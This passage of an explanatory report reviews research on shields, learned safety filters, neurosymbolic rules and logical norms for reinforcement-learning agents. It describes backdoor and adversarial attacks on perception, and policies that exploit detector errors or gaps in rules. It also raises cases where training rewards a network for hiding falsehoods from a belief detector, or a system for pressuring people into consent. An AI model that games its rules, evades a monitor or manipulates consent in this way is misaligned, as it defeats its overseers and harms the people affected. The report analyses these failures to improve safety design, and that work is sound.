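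Zhang and colleagues derive the system's optimality from the theorem of Oh and colleagues. They note that this gives no guarantee for a learned filter, which only approximates a perfect one and may be wrong in unfamiliar situations. The filter is also a soft constraint, because λ is finite. In a simple test with a moving point that earns more reward outside the permitted area, the full system was safe in every run where safety was possible. When they cut the maximum λ to a quarter of its value, it was safe in 0.01% of those runs.

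### Training a policy to manage without its filter

Designers sometimes have good reasons to remove a filter. With twenty robots, the joint filter of Gadipudi and colleagues took 16.9 milliseconds per step and needed information about every robot, while each robot's own policy took 0.6 milliseconds.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, warn that a policy trained behind a filter "may never internalize the constraint". Their filter uses a control barrier function *h*, which is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary. The agent may approach the boundary only at a limited rate,

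dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is now a constant of the filter. If *h* is the distance to a wall and α is 1 per second, a robot 2 metres away may approach at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot 10 centimetres away at up to 10 centimetres per second. During training, the filter enforces this condition and the reward also penalises proposals that violate it. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with no filter running.

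Gadipudi and colleagues applied the same idea to teams, using a different learning algorithm. A single robot collided in at most 4% of episodes, but teams of three collided in between 3% and 67%. In the setting where the ordinary filtered policy collided in 98.3% of episodes, the added penalties reduced the collision rate to 44%, but only 11% of the robots reached their goals. Every route through a crowded crossing passes close to something, so the reward discouraged all of them.

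Their own method copies the filter's corrections into the policy. A program generates situations in which robots are about to collide, the filter supplies a safe action for each, and the policy learns to imitate it. The robots never have to enter these situations during training. The policy also learns from reward, but only through actions that the filter executed. Policies that used each robot's local view had no collisions in 1,800 unfiltered test episodes. Policies that observed the whole scene still collided in 7% to 8% of episodes in the most crowded setting.

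Gadipudi and colleagues also prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take robots past their safety margins. If the robots control their velocity directly and the policy never exceeds the permitted rate of approach by more than *v*, no robot goes further than *v*/α past the edge of its margin. With α = 1 per second and an excess of 5 centimetres per second, this is 5 centimetres, so a margin wider than that rules out a collision. The proof holds only if the excess stays within *v* in every situation that the robots actually reach. For robots with inertia, the bound is too loose to be useful, so the team measured their safety by experiment.

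A hard filter constrains the executed action, and the policy tends to act safely without the filter only after additional training of this kind. Even then, the tendency may not extend beyond the situations covered in training. Gadipudi and colleagues tested a policy that had trained with three robots. It had no collisions with three, but with sixteen in the arena, 7% of episodes included a collision.

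## Do the rules hold when perception fails or is attacked?

Suppose engineers train a pedestrian detector on labelled images, test it, and then freeze it. Perception trained by reward can drift, but reward cannot change this detector's output for a given image. Reward still affects which images the detector receives, because it trains the policy that decides where the car goes.

### How a policy finds a fixed detector's mistakes

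Imagine that the car can take any of 100 routes, each with an obstacle that it should slow down for. On each route, the detector has a 1% chance of missing the obstacle, independently of the other routes. When it does, the shield lets the car drive at full speed, and the car earns more reward. The chance that the detector misreads at least one route is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If training tries every route and keeps the one with the highest reward, the car ends up on a misread route 63% of the time. With the same detector, a car that picked its route at random would do so 1% of the time. To bring the 63% down to 1%, the engineers would have to cut the detector's miss rate to about one in 10,000.

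The calculation assumes that the detector makes the same mistake every time the car takes that route, for example because a grey bollard looks like the road behind it. If the misses came from random camera noise, every route would earn the same reward on average, and training wouldn't favor any of them. The calculation also assumes that the penalty for collisions is too small to cancel the gain from speed. Finally, mistakes on different routes may not be independent. The figure would fall to 1% if one cause, such as fog, produced all the mistakes at once, and rise to 100% if no two routes were ever misread together.

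A detector's error rate on a fixed set of test images measures how often it fails in situations that weren't chosen for their effect on it. Errors that optimisation selects for can be far more common, and the test images can't show how common. To measure them, engineers would have to label the situations that the trained policy visits. A higher error rate there wouldn't prove that optimisation had selected for errors, since any move to unfamiliar roads can raise it. A clearer sign would be a rise in missed obstacles without a rise in imaginary ones, because only the misses increase the policy's reward.

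There is little direct evidence. In the 2023 shield study, an agent with frozen sensors learned to commit violations that earned reward. This may be a case of the rules failing because perception failed, but the violation totals don't show whether the violations happened where the sensors were wrong.

### Safety filters built on learned predictions

Robot safety filters often use a world model, a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how that state will change after each action. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) studied what happens when such a model has to predict situations missing from its training data.

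The filter calculates a safety value for each latent state *z*. Leaving out a discount factor, it is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a V(z′) },

where ℓ(z) is negative if *z* is a failure, and z′ is the predicted state after action *a*. A negative V means that the robot will fail whatever it does. If the task policy proposes an action that leads to a low value, the filter substitutes an action from a fallback policy, which has learned to choose the actions with the highest V.

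That maximum over actions is a form of selection, because training searches a fixed world model for the action with the best predicted outcome. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for an unfamiliar action, the fallback policy will tend to choose that action. In one example, a simulated car drives into a forbidden region that never appeared in training. The world model predicts that the car will jump to a safe position elsewhere, so entering the region looks harmless.

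Seo and colleagues tested their remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. They trained several networks to predict the next latent state and measured how much the networks disagreed, after subtracting the randomness that each network itself expected. The filter treats a state as a failure if the disagreement exceeds a threshold. The table gives the results of 1,000 test runs, some of which ended without success or failure:

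| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with disagreement measure | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Same, without subtracting expected randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The plain filter missed or mishandled many dangers, which Seo and colleagues attribute to it overestimating the safety of unfamiliar actions. Their experiment doesn't separate failures caused by selection from those that any gap in the data would cause. The task policy was also trained before the filter existed, so it could not have learned the filter's mistakes.

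The filter is sensitive to the threshold. In a simpler test with a car, raising the threshold by 0.3 cut the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%. The team sets the threshold with a statistical method that guarantees a limit on how often the filter raises false alarms on familiar data, but not on how often it misses unfamiliar dangers.

### Errors that cause no disagreement

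Several networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, trained a world model on a simulated car and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The networks' disagreement score hardly changed when the car entered the area, and it stayed below the alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

At each step, their own filter measures the world model's prediction error by comparing the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It then sets a radius around the next prediction, large enough to cover a share 1 − α of recent errors, and uses the lowest safety value within that radius. The value of α starts at 0.2. It drops by 0.04 when the next error falls outside the radius, which tends to make the radius grow, and rises by 0.01 when the error falls inside. The two changes balance when about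 one error in five falls outside.

Cao and Bansal tested the filter on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. In 480 runs, they replayed recorded throws, some of which would have missed, and counted how many each of four filters rescued. When the camera images arrived ten steps (about two-thirds of a second) late, the best rival filter rescued 50% fewer throws than theirs. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the disagreement-based filter also kept a high rescue rate. In a separate simulation with altered conditions, that filter had the fewest failures, but it intervened so often that the robot frequently stalled.

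The researchers chose these disturbances, so the results concern ordinary error. The guarantee is also weak. With the tomato experiment's settings, the theorem guarantees at least a 75% probability that the error will exceed the radius on no more than 55% of the steps in a 170-step run. This limits how often prediction errors are large, but it doesn't guarantee safety. It also requires the new run to resemble the calibration runs, and Cao and Bansal note that the filter itself can break this requirement by causing recovery movements absent from those runs.

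The method can also miss pedestrians in dark coats. If the network that interprets the images never detects the pedestrian, the predicted and inferred states can still agree perfectly.

### Tampering with one fact

An attacker deliberately searches for a detector's mistakes. *Does Symbolic Knowledge Prevent Adversarial Fooling?* (Teso, 2020) gives a small example in which logical rules make matters worse, although they might be expected to help because a false fact is likely to conflict with other facts.

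A network reads two handwritten digits between 1 and 4, under a rule that they add up to 5. The first picture shows a 1, which the network recognises with a probability of 0.9. The second shows a 4 but is hard to read, so the network gives all four digits nearly equal probabilities, with 4 slightly ahead. The network reads both digits correctly with or without the rule, but the rule raises the probability of the correct pair from 0.23 to 0.9.

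Now an attacker alters the first picture so that the network gives 2 a probability of 0.9. Without the rule, the network reads the pair as 2 and 4, which is one mistake. With the rule, the best permitted pair is 2 and 3, so both digits are wrong, again with a probability of about 0.9.

Rules can also repair a false fact. In an example from Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, an attacker makes a classifier give a speed-limit sign a probability of 0.9 of being a stop sign, while a separate shape detector correctly finds no octagon. A soft rule that stop signs are octagons, with weight *w*, lowers the probability to

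0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1eʷ).

At *w* = 1.5, the weight in the paper's experiments, this comes to 0.67. "Stop sign" becomes the less likely answer only when the weight exceeds 2.2. In both examples, the rule lets one detector's output change the conclusion about another. This helps when the more confident detector is right and does harm when the attacker has manipulated that detector.

### Which answers an attacker can reach

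A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model works normally until a certain mark appears in the input, then gives the attacker's chosen answer. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) compared DeepProbLog with ordinary networks under eight settings: four kinds of attack, each aimed either at one particular answer or at any wrong answer. In each comparison, both systems had the same image-reading network, training data and training procedure, and differed only in the last step, which was a logic program in DeepProbLog and a learned layer in the ordinary network.

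In two of the four tasks, the system reads a handwritten digit and adds it to, or multiplies it by, a given number. In the third, it identifies a piece of clothing, given a second item that must suit the same season and go on a different part of the body. The fourth is the synthetic driving task from rsbench. The attacker can affect how the system reads the image but can't change the rules, the given number or the second item of clothing.

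This restriction limits what a backdoor can do. Suppose the attacker wants every sum to come out as 13. If the mark makes the network read a 7, the answer is 13 only when the known number is 6. The network sees only the picture, so it can't adjust its misreading to the known number. Corallo and colleagues call the best success rate that the rules allow the target's reachability:

R(y) = max_z Pr_c[ K(z, c) = y ].

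Here *z* is the reported concept, *c* is the known fact, K(z, c) is the answer the rules derive from them, and *y* is the attacker's target. The probability is over the test cases the system normally gets right and whose correct answer isn't *y*. When the image supplies every fact, as in the driving task, R is 1 if some combination of concepts leads to the target and 0 if none does. Anyone who knows the rules and how often each known fact occurs can calculate R without training a network.

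The table compares reachability with measured success rates, averaged over five training runs. It gives the range across three of the attacks and leaves out the fourth, which failed on both arithmetic tasks even against ordinary networks.

| Task and target | Reachability | Success against DeepProbLog | Success against ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 13 | 0.11 | 8–10% | 84–100% |
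| Multiplication, 0 | 1.00 | 91–100% | 93–100% |
| Multiplication, 13 | 0.00 | 0% | 60–89% |
| Multiplication, 24 | 0.10 | 7–10% | 80–90% |
| Clothing, T-shirt | 0.61 | 58–59% | 98–99% |
| Clothing, bag | 0.81 | 80–82% | 99–100% |
| Driving, forward | 1.00 | 59–97% | 51–98% |
| Driving, stop | 1.00 | 48–98% | 52–98% |
| Driving, forward and stop | 0.00 | 0% | 42–100% |

No two digits multiply to 13, so DeepProbLog never gave that answer. Any number times 0 is 0, so an attacker aiming for 0 needs to cause only one misreading, and the rules offered almost no protection. In the driving task, the rules completely blocked the contradictory answer, but attacks aimed at "forward" or "stop" worked about as well as against the ordinary network.

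For a car, those permitted answers are the dangerous ones. An attacker who wants an accident only needs to make the car drive forward, not go and stop at the same time. The rule must permit driving forward in some situations, or the car would never move.

When any wrong answer counted as a success, the rules helped even less on some tasks. For addition, the same three attacks succeeded against DeepProbLog in 83% to 93% of cases, and against the ordinary network in 56% to 98%. These attacks tried to raise every answer by one. The system can do that for sums by reading each digit one too high, but no single misreading raises every product by one. DeepProbLog gave wrong products in 1% to 52% of cases, compared with 80% to 91% for the ordinary network.

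Corallo and colleagues also examined the internal activations of both systems. DeepProbLog's image-reading network had learned to recognise the attacker's mark, and it needed a smaller amount of tampered data to do so than the ordinary network did. The rules only stopped the misreading from producing an impossible answer. Anyone who reused that network with other rules would inherit the backdoor.

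The study suggests adding facts from a source that the attacker can't reach. Suppose the traffic light transmits its colour by radio, and the light is red in 40% of the situations where the car should stop. Misreading the camera image can't produce "go" in those situations, so the reachability of "go" falls from 1 to 0.6. Most of the remaining 60% involve pedestrians at green lights, where the radio signal doesn't help because pedestrians don't transmit one.

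### Other comparisons with ordinary networks

Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025), in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, studied attackers who alter only the inputs of a finished system. They used Scallop, a language similar to DeepProbLog that considers only the most probable explanations of an answer. The table shows how much of each system's accuracy was lost under attack, with ranges for different Scallop settings:

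| Task | Ordinary network | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of three digits | 18% | 7% |
| Counting 3s and 4s in five pictures | 31% | 7–9% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 97% | 94–97% |
| Leaves | 60% | 68–79% |
| Spoken words | 66% | 81–87% |
| Whether a path joins two dots | 71% | 97–99% |

The most dramatic result was on sums of five digits, where the attack caused a loss of 99% for the ordinary network and about 10% for the system with rules. This result is hard to interpret because the ordinary network was only 28% accurate before the attack. The counting task is a fairer comparison, since both systems started at about 98% accuracy.

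The arithmetic results differ from those of Corallo and colleagues, who found little protection for addition when any wrong answer counted as a successful attack. The difference probably depends on what the attacker can influence. An ordinary network has to learn addition, so small changes to the input can disrupt both its addition and its digit reading. With fixed rules, they can disrupt only the digit reading. If the attacker has already corrupted the digit reading during training, fixed rules lose this advantage.

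In the task with two dots, the system was meant to find the dots and the segments of the path. Instead, it learned a reasoning shortcut, signalling its answer by switching a single reported dot on or off in the same part of every image. It was as accurate as the ordinary network but lost almost all of that accuracy under attack. Richards and colleagues connect the shortcut with the vulnerability. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one task, and rules also increased vulnerability on the leaf and speech tasks, where they report no shortcut.

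### Verifying perception and logic together

Several methods offer guarantees that cover the detector as well as the rule, and each requires an assumption that engineers would have to check. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) combines the compiled rule and the networks that feed it into one large calculation. The method starts with a range for each pixel, such as its recorded value plus or minus 0.0001, and computes a range for each later quantity. If the final range for the probability of obeying the rule lies entirely above 0.5, no image within the starting ranges can push that probability below 0.5.

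The ranges always include every possible value, so a positive result is a proof. They are often wider than necessary, so a negative result doesn't mean that a harmful change exists. Calculating the exact ranges is impractical, because the extreme values may lie at any combination of upper and lower limits, and *n* network outputs have 2ⁿ combinations.

The team applied the method to dashboard videos with two networks, one for detecting red lights and cars in front and one for choosing whether to brake. The rule was to brake if there was either hazard, and never to brake and accelerate together. The method certified the following shares of the test images:

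| Largest change per pixel | Certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.00005 | 92.7% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, even the largest of these changes is about a quarter of the smallest brightness step an ordinary digital image can record. Manginas and colleagues expect that training networks with verification in mind would allow much larger changes.

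Even then, the method would check the rule only against the hazards the detector reports. If the detector misses a red light and the other network accelerates, the method can still certify the image.

### Sets of answers with a guaranteed hit rate

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. For a rate of 90%, engineers might take 99 labelled images and score each by 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the 90th-smallest score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.3. The guarantee holds for any network, however poor, as long as the old and new images are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

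In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2026) build one set of possible concept combinations and another of possible actions, then remove any member of either set that the rule makes incompatible with the other set. Suppose the action set contains only "stop", and the concept set contains "red light only" and "neither hazard". Under the rule, "neither hazard" leads to "go", so the method removes it. If the rule is correct and each set contains the truth at least 95% of the time before the removal, both still contain it at least 90% of the time afterwards.

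If the rule omits cyclists, the correct answer may be "neither hazard, stop", which the method can then remove. Bortolotti and colleagues prove that the guaranteed rate falls in proportion to how often the rules fail in this way. The method also needs images with concept labels. If engineers calibrate 21 concepts separately and allow a total error of 10%, each concept is allowed less than 0.5%, which makes the sets large. A reasoning shortcut also makes the sets large. When the network confidently misreads a concept in most of the labelled images, the threshold rises until the concept set contains almost everything.

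An attacker's changes break exchangeability, so the conformal guarantee no longer holds. Kang and colleagues restore it for changes up to a fixed total size. They calculate how far such a change could move each detector's output, carry those limits through the rules, and enlarge the prediction sets accordingly. When they attacked systems designed for a 90% hit rate, ordinary conformal prediction fell below 90% and their method stayed above it. They also prove that, with high probability, adding rules improves the hit rate over a single classifier, provided that the extra detectors and the rules are informative enough.

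None of this accounts for how a policy selects its actions. A 99% hit rate is an average over situations like those in the calibration data. A policy that picks the best of 100 routes can pick one that falls in the 1% of misses, even if no pixels have been altered.

### Allowing for everything that may be there

A shield can also account for the car not observing everything. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* tracks every state the world could be in, given the agent's past actions and observations. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of those states is the real one. This requires a model of which events are possible, but not their probabilities.

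For rules about avoiding bad states, the paper proves that the guarantee holds if the model includes every transition that can really occur. Extra transitions only make the shield more cautious. If the rule also requires the agent to reach a goal, the model must include every transition that can really occur and no others. In both cases, the model must also correctly describe which observations each state can produce.

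This last requirement is hard to meet with a camera. If the model leaves out the possibility that the camera shows an empty road when a pedestrian is there, the guarantee fails whenever that happens. If the model includes it, an image of an empty road never rules out a pedestrian, and the shield may never let the car move. Using probabilities can avoid this problem, but then engineers again have to estimate how often the detector errs.

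### A second sensor

Another approach is to compare sensors that fail in different ways. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) considers an attacker who falsifies a vehicle's distance in data from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The false position can be more than 40 metres off and still line up with the vehicle in the camera image, so checking objects individually does not reveal the attack.

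The system describes each sensor's view as a list of relations, such as "the van is in front of the truck", and compares the lists. In the simulated scene presented in detail, the relation between a van and a truck differed between the two sensors, which exposed the attack. This is a feasibility study and doesn't measure how often the comparison works or raises a false alarm. It also assumes that the attacker can't alter all sensors consistently at the same time.

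A second sensor could help against selection too. If the camera and the lidar each miss 1% of obstacles independently, both miss the same one 0.01% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 100 routes has an obstacle that neither sensor detects is then about 1%, down from 63%. But heavy rain can impair both sensors, and some objects are hard for either to detect. If both miss the same obstacle 0.1% of the time, the chance rises to almost 10%. Engineers therefore need to measure how often the two sensors fail together, which they can't learn by testing each one separately.

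## What does this mean for writing AI values as logical rules?

Some researchers want to enforce ethics and law on AI systems the way a shield enforces a speed limit. People would write the norms in logic, where anyone can read, debate and amend them, and a separate component would apply them to a system that has learned everything else from data. Values that a policy learns in training are harder to amend. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) point out in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* that engineers have to retrain such a policy from scratch whenever a norm changes.

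Norms need a richer logic than the driving rule does. A norm still applies after someone breaks it, it can have exceptions, and breaking it can create a new duty, such as the duty to apologise. Logicians developed deontic logic, the logic of obligations, prohibitions and permissions, to express these features.

### A supervisor for Pac-Man

Neufeld and colleagues built a normative supervisor, a program that checks every move of a trained policy against a list of norms. At each step, it translates the state of the game and the norms into logical statements. A theorem prover works out which moves are forbidden, and the policy takes its highest-rated move among the rest. If every move is forbidden, the supervisor looks for the least bad one by scoring each move as the number of norms it respects minus the number it overrides.

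The test case was a "vegan" Pac-Man. In the ordinary game, eating a power pellet makes the ghosts scared for a while, and Pac-Man earns points by eating them. The vegan norm forbids this. The table shows 1,000 games for each set of norms, all with the same policy, which had learned to chase ghosts for points:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
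| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.04 |
| Also avoid the power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Also avoid the areas around them | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The vegan norm worked well. In nearly all the remaining violations, Pac-Man was caught between two scared ghosts and had no permitted move. The stricter norms ended the violations, but the one in the last row made winning impossible, because the areas it forbids contain food that Pac-Man must eat. Pac-Man could still win while avoiding only the pellets, but usually lost, partly because the policy had no information about the new norm. When the supervisor blocked the policy's best move, its second choice was sometimes to stand still, and Pac-Man could stay there until a ghost caught it.

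A milder norm that protected only the blue ghost had a gap. In one of the first 100 games, Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor approved the move, but it became scared a moment later, and Pac-Man ate it without breaking any norm. Neufeld and colleagues added a rule against entering places where this could happen, but a better-trained policy ate no blue ghosts in 1,000 games even without that rule.

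That last result is less reassuring than it looks, because the policy had learned to play without the supervisor, so training gave it no incentive to find gaps in the norms. A policy trained for points with the supervisor in place would have that incentive, since eating a ghost in a way the norms fail to block earns as many points as eating any other.

### Restraining bolts

Unlike the supervisor, which blocks actions, a restraining bolt (named after a device that controls droids in *Star Wars*) changes the reward. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that serves drinks and snacks at a party. The robot detects where the people and the food are. The bolt has its own sensors, which identify each guest and detect their age and what they have already received. The rule is that everybody gets exactly one drink and one snack,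 and that minors get no alcohol. The bolt gives the robot an extra reward whenever events satisfy the rule, and also signals how much of the rule is complete.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that a standard learning algorithm can find the best policy for the combined reward, even though the robot never receives the guests' ages. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to follow the rule in about a minute. A bolt is a soft constraint in this report's terms, and De Giacomo and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will obey it, even after training, because it may require something the agent can't do.

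They suggest that in practice a commercial face-recognition service could supply the ages. The rule would then forbid serving alcohol to anyone the service judges to be too young. The robot could serve a beer to a sixteen-year-old who looks twenty and still receive its full reward.

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found another problem when they used bolts for conditional norms. Their agent is a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. The merchant satisfies the norm "if you are at a tree, do not cut wood" at every step it spends away from trees. If a bolt rewards compliance, the merchant can therefore earn reward by walking in circles, and agents in their experiments did get stuck in cycles.

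They work through a small case in which the merchant earns 50 points for each item gathered and 100 for each item delivered. It starts in an area full of bandits, where it can stall for 15 steps before losing 50 points. Let *r* be the bolt's reward per step and let γ be 0.9. For obeying the norm to pay better than cutting the wood, *r* has to be more than

50 + 100γ⁶ ≈ 103.

The agent earns more reward by obeying the norm and finishing the job than by stalling among the bandits only if *r* is less than 60. No reward meets both conditions. This is vacuous satisfaction again, except that the agent is now rewarded for it. The remedy was to make the bolt penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance.

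By 2026 the method worked with deep neural networks. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) trained Pac-Man agents with penalties for violating norms and used a program to search for suitable penalty sizes. Without norms, an agent trained with DQN, a standard algorithm, ate 3.7 ghosts per game. Under the vegan norm it ate 0.009 per game and won 93% of its games, but its average score fell from 1,490 to 869.

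The team also set up a conflict between the vegan norm and a more important duty to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points. The best compromise is to eat exactly one ghost. Agents trained with a second standard algorithm, PPO, came close, eating 1.03 ghosts per game and missing the duty in 3.6% of games. DQN agents missed the duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. When the agents had to learn from screen pixels, training failed altogether on the conflicting norms.

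Even when the network took pixels as input, the game itself determined whether Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. Neufeld and colleagues assume that this labelling is correct, and they warn that a learned labeller could lead to undeserved or missing penalties. Their results show that a network can learn a norm from penalties when the penalties are based on correct labels.

### Norms that have to be weighed

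Norms often have an order of priority, and the 2026 paper explains why making that order strict, as a logical rule might seem to do, can go wrong. For example, a self-driving car's first norm might be to avoid collisions, with its passenger's wishes second. Leaving the garage always carries some risk of a collision, so a car that follows this order strictly will never leave.

Neufeld and colleagues therefore rate a policy by a weighted sum. It adds the agent's reward, as a share of the maximum, to

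Σ_i b^w(i) · (1 − vᵢ),

where vᵢ is how often the policy breaks norm *i*, as a share of the maximum possible, w(i) is the norm's rank, and *b* sets how much each rank counts. With b = 10, as in most of their tests, a norm of rank 2 has a weight of 100 and a norm of rank 1 has a weight of 10. Breaking the first one percentage point more often is then as bad as breaking the second ten points more often. The norms as written do not determine *b*. Somebody has to choose it, and in a car it would settle how much collision risk a punctual arrival is worth. A logical rule book can make this choice easier to find, but it can't remove it.

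Other researchers analyse the agent before deployment. In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024) present one algorithm that checks whether an agent has the right obligations and another that changes its policy to meet them. They argue that working in logic makes the trade-offs more transparent than adjusting rewards. Their examples are toy grid worlds and simplified models of neural policies. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) starts from the same logic and leaves conflicts between norms to future work.

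### From a written policy to a formula

Most real norms are written in prose, and someone has to translate them into logic. In the Pac-Man and merchant studies, specialists in the logic of norms translated one-sentence rules for toy worlds, and both translations went wrong at first. The check for "do not eat the blue ghost" could still let Pac-Man eat one, and the formula for "do not cut wood" gave the merchant a reason to walk in circles.

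Longer documents multiply the risk. Imagine a shop that wants a language model to handle refunds under a policy with 30 clauses. If each clause has a 98% chance of a correct translation, independently of the others, the chance that the whole policy is correct is 0.98³⁰, or about 55%. The policy might say that staff "may refund a late order if the customer has a good reason". A translator can easily turn this permission into an obligation, so that the model has to refund every such order. A correct version would be

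refund → late ∧ good reason,

where → means "only if" and ∧ means "and". The order database settles whether the parcel was late. No database records good reasons, so a language model would probably have to judge them, and a customer with a moving story could influence its judgement. The formula would be correct, and the model could still pay out to the wrong people.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests that AI systems could help by criticising a proposed specification or by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree. Whoever wrote the refund policy could then decide those cases, which is much easier than reading formulas. But comparing two specifications can't reveal a mistake that both share, and two translations by similar models will probably share some.

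Tests of a translation also need to measure both the violation rate and the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes, because the violation rate means little by itself. A formula that blocks every refund has no violations, but it blocks legitimate refunds too, just as the most cautious Pac-Man agent ate no ghosts but lost every game.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose the most ambitious version. Their position paper describes systems with three parts. A world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

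They mainly argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for dangerous systems. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. They draw a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4%, and they connect this improvement with better theory.

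The paper ranks specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. At level 3, people write formal rules for a few properties that are fairly easy to define. At level 4, the rules are still logical, but neural networks link human concepts to the physical world, as in a symbolic constraint layer. At level 7, the specification covers everything that humans might want. Level 4 ranks above level 3 because it can express more. The ranking doesn't account for how likely each kind is to work, and level 3 may well be more likely to work than level 4.

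### Four premises

The argument that a logical rule makes a system behave well needs four premises:

1. The rule is correct and complete.
2. Its terms are grounded.
3. Training cannot reshape the grounding.
4. The grounding holds in the situations that the system itself brings about.

If all four premises are true and the constraint is hard, the system follows the norm in the world. The logic contributes only the hard constraint. The premises can be much more plausible for some rules than for others, as two short prohibitions show.

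The first premise needs some care for a warehouse robot with the rule "do not enter the marked zone". A robot that moves at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 1 metre to stop. If it reacts after a tenth of a second and its position reading can be off by 5 centimetres, the shield has to intervene 1.25 metres before the line. Leaving out this margin would repeat the mistake of the racing car whose rule ignored inertia. The engineers must also decide whether the robot may reach into the zone or push a crate into it. But people in the warehouse can answer these questions, and they will mostly agree.

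The second premise is easy to check, because anyone can measure the robot's true position with a tape measure. The third holds if the position comes from fixed beacons, which have no parameters for training on reward to change. The fourth is harder to guarantee, because during training the robot might find an aisle where metal shelves distort the signal and make a forbidden short cut look permitted. If the zone is marked by tape on the floor that a camera has to detect, the robot could also hide the zone by setting a pallet down on the tape. Defining the zone by coordinates prevents the pallet problem, and surveying the places where the trained robot drives would reveal the bad aisle. Every premise can fail here, but the engineers can test each one.

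"Do not deceive" is about as short. A first attempt at a formula might forbid a system to do all of the following at once:

asserts(*p*) ∧ believes(not *p*) ∧ intends(listener believes *p*).

This rule fails the first premise in both directions. It allows a sales assistant to truthfully praise a used car's new brakes so that the buyer won't ask about the engine, yet forbids an assistant to help keep a surprise party secret. Adding "misleads by omission" would cover the used car, but everyone constantly omits things, and which omissions mislead depends on what the listener needed to know.

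Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the second premise. Verifying that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful requires a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which is difficult for a black-box model. They add that a rule against lying raises similar issues.

The third premise is harder to satisfy for a detector of beliefs than for a detector of pedestrians. Training a car does not change what pedestrians look like, so engineers can freeze the pedestrian detector and its outputs will keep their meaning. A belief detector has to read the internal activations of the network being trained. Even if engineers freeze the detector, further training can change how the network represents a statement it has reason to treat as false, and the detector's old reading may no longer apply. If a shield blocks every message the detector flags, training rewards any change that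 stops the flags. The network can stop them by becoming honest or by representing falsehoods differently, and both changes earn the same reward.

The fourth premise is weak for almost any rule about people. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the use of powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and that designers should assume it will. They also give a formula for the cost. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy with a proof of safety will in fact stay safe with probability at least

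(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Over 1,000 steps, that is only 37% with ε = 0.001, but 99.9% with ε = 0.000001. However, ε has to hold for the steps this particular policy takes, and optimizing for reward can push the policy towards situations the model gets wrong.

Consent shows the problem most clearly. A system that may act only with a person's consent has a reason to obtain it, and a persuasive system can do so by flattering, pressuring or exhausting the person. Once the person says yes, the rule is satisfied. The pallet on the tape raised the same problem, but in that case the rule could fall back on coordinates, and consent has no equivalent measurement.

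### Terms without agreed labels

All the remedies for bad grounding in the earlier sections eventually depend on people who can say what an example shows. Two annotators may disagree about whether a dark shape in a photograph is a pedestrian, but a pedestrian either was or wasn't there when the picture was taken. Annotators often still disagree about whether a value term applies even when they know all the facts, for reasons that differ from term to term.

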